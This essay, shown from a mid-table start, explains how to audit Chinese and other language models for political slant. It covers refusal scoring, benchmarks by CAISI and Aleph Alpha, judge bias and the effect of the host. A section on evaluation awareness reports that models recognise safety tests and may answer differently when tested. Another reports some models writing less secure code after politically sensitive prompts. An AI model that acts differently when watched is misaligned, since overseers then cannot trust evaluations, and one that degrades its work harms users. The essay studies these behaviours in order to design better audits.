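| Slanted data | The slant remains | Recovers little if the data held only one account | Already has the slant | The slant appears wherever the data was one-sided, especially in the same language |
| Value disposition | The stance remains | May recover facts but leaves judgements unchanged | May or may not have the stance | The stance persists |

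Only the last column identifies a value disposition. The rows can overlap because "slanted data" refers to a stance's source and "value disposition" refers to its scope. A model that learned from one-sided news to favour every government would belong in both of the last two rows.

Suppose an app leaves 60 of 100 sensitive questions unanswered and a downloaded copy of the same model leaves 35. Elicitation recovers the central fact for 28 of those 35, and the base model assigns a higher probability to the true account than to the official one for 26 of the 28. When the auditor moves the events to an invented country, the model excuses the government 7% of the time and a comparison model does so 6% of the time. The auditor could report that something in the service adds about 25 non-answers, that post-training caused the model to withhold most of the other 35 answers, and that the model's stance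 toward the real government shows no sign of extending to other governments. The results wouldn't show why the developer trained the model this way, or whether the model learned the facts behind the seven questions where elicitation failed.

### How refusals change a score

Many audits place each answer on a scale and publish the average. On Ozerov's scale for Vals AI, for example, −1 is least favourable to China and +1 most favourable. A refusal has no obvious place on such a scale. If a model refuses a share $q$ of the questions, its other answers average $m$, and the auditor gives each refusal the value $v$, the score is

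$$S = (1-q)\,m + q\,v.$$

For a model that refuses 40% of the questions and averages +0.4 on the rest, the score depends heavily on $v$:

| How the auditor treats a refusal | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As neutral (0) | $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0$ | 0.24 |
| Leaves it out | $0.4$ | 0.40 |
| As fully pro-government (+1) | $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 1$ | 0.64 |

All three choices are defensible. Scoring refusals as zero treats silence as neutral. Leaving them out describes only the answers that users receive. Scoring them +1 reflects the view that silence about a massacre helps the government responsible for it. The choice can reverse a ranking. A second model that never refuses and averages +0.30 looks more pro-government than the first if refusals count as zero, but less pro-government under either of the other methods.

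Leaving refusals out would do little harm if the model refused at random, since the answered questions would then represent the whole set. But models refuse some topics far more than others. Suppose the 100 questions include 50 mild ones, which the model answers with an average of +0.3, and 50 sensitive ones, of which it answers only 10, with an average of +0.9. The 60 answers average

$$\frac{50 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{60} = 0.40.$$

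If the 40 missing answers resembled the other sensitive ones, the average for all 100 questions would be 0.60. If the model refused exactly when it would have criticised the government, and those answers averaged −0.5, the average for all 100 would be 0.04. The published answers fit both possibilities equally well.

Elicitation can supply some of the missing answers, but the method may influence their content. In Cyberey and Evans's experiments, a distilled DeepSeek model produced three different accounts of Taiwan's status, depending on how strongly the researchers changed its activations. An elicited opinion is therefore a poor replacement for the withheld one.

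For yes-or-no questions, an auditor can avoid guessing by giving bounds. If a share $a$ of all attempts produces "yes" and a share $q$ produces refusals, the share of "yes" answers without refusals would lie between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad a+q.$$

Suppose the question is whether a government was right to use force. In 100 attempts, the model answers yes 42 times, answers no 18 times and refuses 40 times. Of its answers, 70% are yes, but the bounds run from 42% to 82%, so the auditor can't establish that the model leans towards yes. Allowing for chance in a sample of 100 widens the range to roughly 32% to 90%. A second model that says yes 50 times, says no 40 times and refuses 10 times has bounds of 50% to 60%, before allowing for chance. That range lies inside the first model's, so the auditor can't rank the two.

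A refusal may also have a cause other than censorship. For ten of the nineteen models in *InfoOps Bench*, compliance was less than 10 percentage points lower on claims critical of China than on benign ones. A low overall compliance rate could reflect caution about influence operations in some models and a restriction on China in others. An audit should therefore report refusal rates by topic alongside the average for the answers.

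### What CAISI measured

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

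The political test had 190 free-response questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The underlying rates were lower than "four times" may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's V3.1, compared with 2% to 3% for American models. These figures indicate how often particular versions repeated particular narratives, but not whether the narratives came from post-training or from Chinese web text.

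CAISI applied a larger version of the test to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so scores from the two reports aren't comparable. However, it also ran DeepSeek's R1-0528 on the new questions, and that model scored similarly to Kimi in Chinese.

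The score that NIST describes as a measure of censorship is closer to a measure of official-line answers. A reply that only apologises contains no talking points, so under the published definition it would seem to lower the score. A model that refused every question could appear less censored than one that answered them all and occasionally repeated a talking point. Reporting the refusal rate separately would prevent this misreading.

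CAISI's later report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covers only capability and cost, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's political answers had changed. But its procedures would suit a value audit. CAISI itself ran the model on cloud hardware, which in a political test would exclude DeepSeek's server filters. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check for configuration errors. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance instead of choosing them by their results, which in a political test would stop an auditor from publishing only the most striking topics.

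### What Aleph Alpha measured

On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. The benchmark classifies each reply as a balanced explanation, a statement of the Chinese Communist Party's position, an evasion or a refusal. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions.

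Models with the same balanced share can behave very differently if they refuse at different rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions. If its balanced share was at least 17%, as it was for the other Chinese models, then about half or more of the answers it gave were balanced. A model with a 17% balanced share that never refused would have given unbalanced or evasive answers to the other 83% of the questions.

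In the benchmark, the Chinese models answered most general questions unrelated to China in a balanced way, which fits a restriction on certain topics better than a broad political value. One exception was Qwen 3.6's answer about censorship in the United States, which began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet. CEIAS found the same kind of shift in answers to its questions about other countries.

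Jarvis AI notes that Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and has a commercial interest in making Chinese competitors look bad. But Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check individual judgements. Its results are evidence of how these models answered these questions, according to one scoring system, but offer little evidence of why they answered that way.

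### Judges with the same politics

Most large audits use an AI model to score the answers, and that judge has its own leanings. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a LessWrong post, found OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to be the least biased model, but the judge was closely related to that model. The result may be correct, but a judge is less likely to detect assumptions it shares with the model it is scoring.

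Adding more judges helps only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three judges misclassifies 20% of borderline answers. If they err independently, a majority vote is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 10\%$$

of cases. If all three learned the same political assumptions and make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and their perfect agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

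Some audits try to avoid relying on a standard of truth by measuring how far a model departs from a group of other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used this approach on 100 questions about China and found that DeepSeek's R1 departed from the comparison models in every category. R1 didn't depart from them significantly on 100 sensitive questions about American politics, so the method wasn't simply detecting that R1 was unusual in general. But the group's consensus may itself be slanted. Most of the comparison models came from Western developers, and a different group could have given a different result.

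Whether an answer is balanced is also a political judgement. In Aleph Alpha's test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and the French model Mistral Small to 92%. Chinese content rules can't have required this 22-point difference, so the score must also reflect something else, such as caution, style or the judge's preferences. Auditors can reduce this problem by scoring checkable facts separately from opinions, using judges from several countries and hiding which model wrote each answer. Human reviewers with different political views should also score a sample, and the audit should report any items they disagree on.

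### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort a score. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, gave models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu a test from Anthropic that uses fictional threats to a model's goals or continued operation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on evaluation awareness. Chow reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%.

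Constantin writes that the models also adjust their behaviour, but a recognition rate alone doesn't establish that. Nor does a rate from dramatic fictional scenarios apply directly to plain questions about Taiwan. If recognition did change political answers, the effect on an audit could be large. Suppose a model gives the official line in 20% of answers when it recognises a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it recognises 60% of the audit questions, the audit would report

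$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 32\%,$$

although users would get the official line half the time.

The error could also go the other way. Chinese developers have to test their models on political questions, so a model may have learned to give the approved answer when it recognises a test. Auditors can check for this by asking the same question in a questionnaire and in an ordinary task, such as editing a travel guide. Different answers could have other causes, including the format itself, but close agreement would suggest that the model isn't changing its answers for the test.

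### Results that belong to one host or version

An auditor who names only a model may attribute to it behavior that comes from the service hosting it. In the study that compared R1 with other models, the version of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not show the departure on Chinese topics. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes differences between Kimi's online and downloadable versions, and between older and newer DeepSeek releases.

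Hosts can affect even non-political work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on companies' annual reports. Through Moonshot's own API, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions. Eight concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese liquor company, and the researchers link this pattern to the names of political leaders. Six concerned the Japanese games company Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. The researchers recommend attributing refusals to both the model and the route used to access it, because an outside host can hide a developer's filter.

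The language of the questions and the developer's home country can each matter as much as the host, though the home country matters less predictably than buyers may assume. In *Europe, we have a problem* (2026), the French commentator Mendès France describes putting sensitive questions to models offered by European companies. Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese and in none of 10 answers in French or English. Ten answers are too few to rule out occasional denials, since a model with a 26% denial rate would still give ten clean answers about one time in 20, but chance can't explain the gap between the languages. An audit that tested Mistral Medium only in French would have missed the denials, and a buyer's policy of avoiding Chinese developers would not have excluded the model.

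### What each level of access allows

The claims an auditor can make depend on the access available:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the audit can claim |
|---|---|---|
| App | Repeat questions and record errors and deleted answers | What users of the service received on certain dates, and whether there are signs of a filter |
| API | Ask thousands of questions, vary the language and country, and often set the system prompt | How the model and host behave together, and how far a stance extends |
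| Weights | Run the model without filters, elicit facts, and examine or edit its activations | Which behaviour comes from the weights, and which facts the model withholds |
| Base model as well | Compare the model before and after post-training | The stage at which the stance entered |
| Training records | Search the data, read the labelling rules and retrain without selected examples | Which data or instructions caused the stance, and sometimes who required them |

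Outsiders can use an API to test the scope of a closed model's stance, but they can learn much less about where the stance came from. Fortune (2026) reports that Waight and colleagues couldn't repeat their training experiment with state-scripted news on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because those companies disclose so little about their training.

Training records can narrow the possible explanations for a model's behavior, but they don't always settle which one is right. In Aleph Alpha's benchmark, Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model, repeated the Party's line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha links this to about 3,500 records that DeepSeek and Qwen models helped produce, which make up only 0.04% of the 9.3 million records in Nvidia's post-training data. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, 30 censored replies were enough to spread a restriction, but they made up about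 3% of the training examples. Aleph Alpha's explanation is plausible, and Nvidia could test it by retraining the model without those 3,500 records. If the model no longer repeated the Party's line, the records would be the cause.

Unlike behavioural tests, records of instructions can show intent. If a labelling guide contained an instruction for workers to prefer the official account of 1989, it would show that somebody wanted that answer. To find out whether the guide worked, an auditor would still need to compare the model before and after the training.

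### Whether a buyer needs to know the cause

For many purposes, only the deployed system's behaviour matters. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on servers in the United States to help guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If a summary leaves out a guest's complaint, the harm to the guest is the same whether the omission came from web data or a regulator. Airbnb can test its deployed system directly on the tasks it performs.

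Behaviour is also easier to measure than its cause, and may be acceptable whatever the cause. In the study of annual reports, 18 refusals remained in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers, or 0.08%. An investment firm could reasonably send those questions to another model and investigate no further. Looking for causes can also make buyers less fair, if they excuse a slant in a domestic model as accidental but treat the same slant in a foreign model as propaganda.

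This reasoning holds as long as the test cases resemble the eventual use. If an auditor finds no political distortion in 300 randomly chosen support conversations, the true rate in such conversations is probably below about 1%. That estimate doesn't apply to a new product that summarises election news. To predict behaviour there, the company needs to know whether the model has a narrow rule about China, a broader trigger for political topics or a general tendency to side with authority.

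A company that plans to retrain a model also needs to know the cause, because each cause calls for a different remedy. Running the weights on another server removes a service filter. Editing out refusals can leave in place answers that follow the official line, and filling a gap in the pre-training data requires new information. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers building on Chinese models had trouble removing the official guidance embedded in them. A developer who mistakes one cause for another may pay for training that hides the behaviour in the tests but leaves it elsewhere.

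Responsibility also depends on the cause. If Mistral Medium's denials came from Chinese web text, Mistral is responsible for failing to catch them, but people there may not have intended them. If a company trained the same denials into a model to satisfy a regulator, the company and the regulator share the responsibility. An auditor can't tell from the 69 answers which of these causes produced them.

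### The House report on Chinese open models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation covered the models' origins, data and training (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). One finding was that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026; House Select Committee on China, 2026).

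The evidence for that finding includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). An ordinary coding benchmark wouldn't reveal such an effect, because it doesn't vary the client's identity. But studies have found effects of different sizes and haven't established the cause. They give good reason to test models with different clients, but less reason to assume that every Chinese model has the flaw.

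According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include evaluating Chinese models systematically and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban would have a narrow waiver process and would depend on who developed a model rather than on the behavior an evaluation would examine.

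An agency can apply a rule based on the developer without running any tests, and a supplier can't evade it by training a model to behave well in an audit. The rule also covers risks that a value audit doesn't measure, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, which is one of the chairmen's main concerns. If ordinary evaluations do miss important differences, a clean result can't fully replace such a rule.

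The developer's country is a crude guide to political behaviour, though. It groups together Chinese models with very different records and excludes Mistral Medium. It also becomes harder to apply as developers build on one another's work. The coding company Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor product, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials" to help buyers trace the models behind a product. It would also have to list models that produced training data to cover a case like Nvidia's, even when the final product contains none of their weights.

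The committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Hosting them there does not change behaviour that is already in the weights, so an agency should assess hosting and political behaviour separately.

A value audit would be most useful in the waiver process. An agency could require results for the exact version and host in the contract, in every language the service will use, on tasks from the planned work. The auditor would report refusals separately, vary the client's identity and include cases outside China. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. An agency could therefore demand more evidence about the causes of a model's behaviour when the system would be slow to replace,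 and rely on tests of the behaviour itself for the rest.
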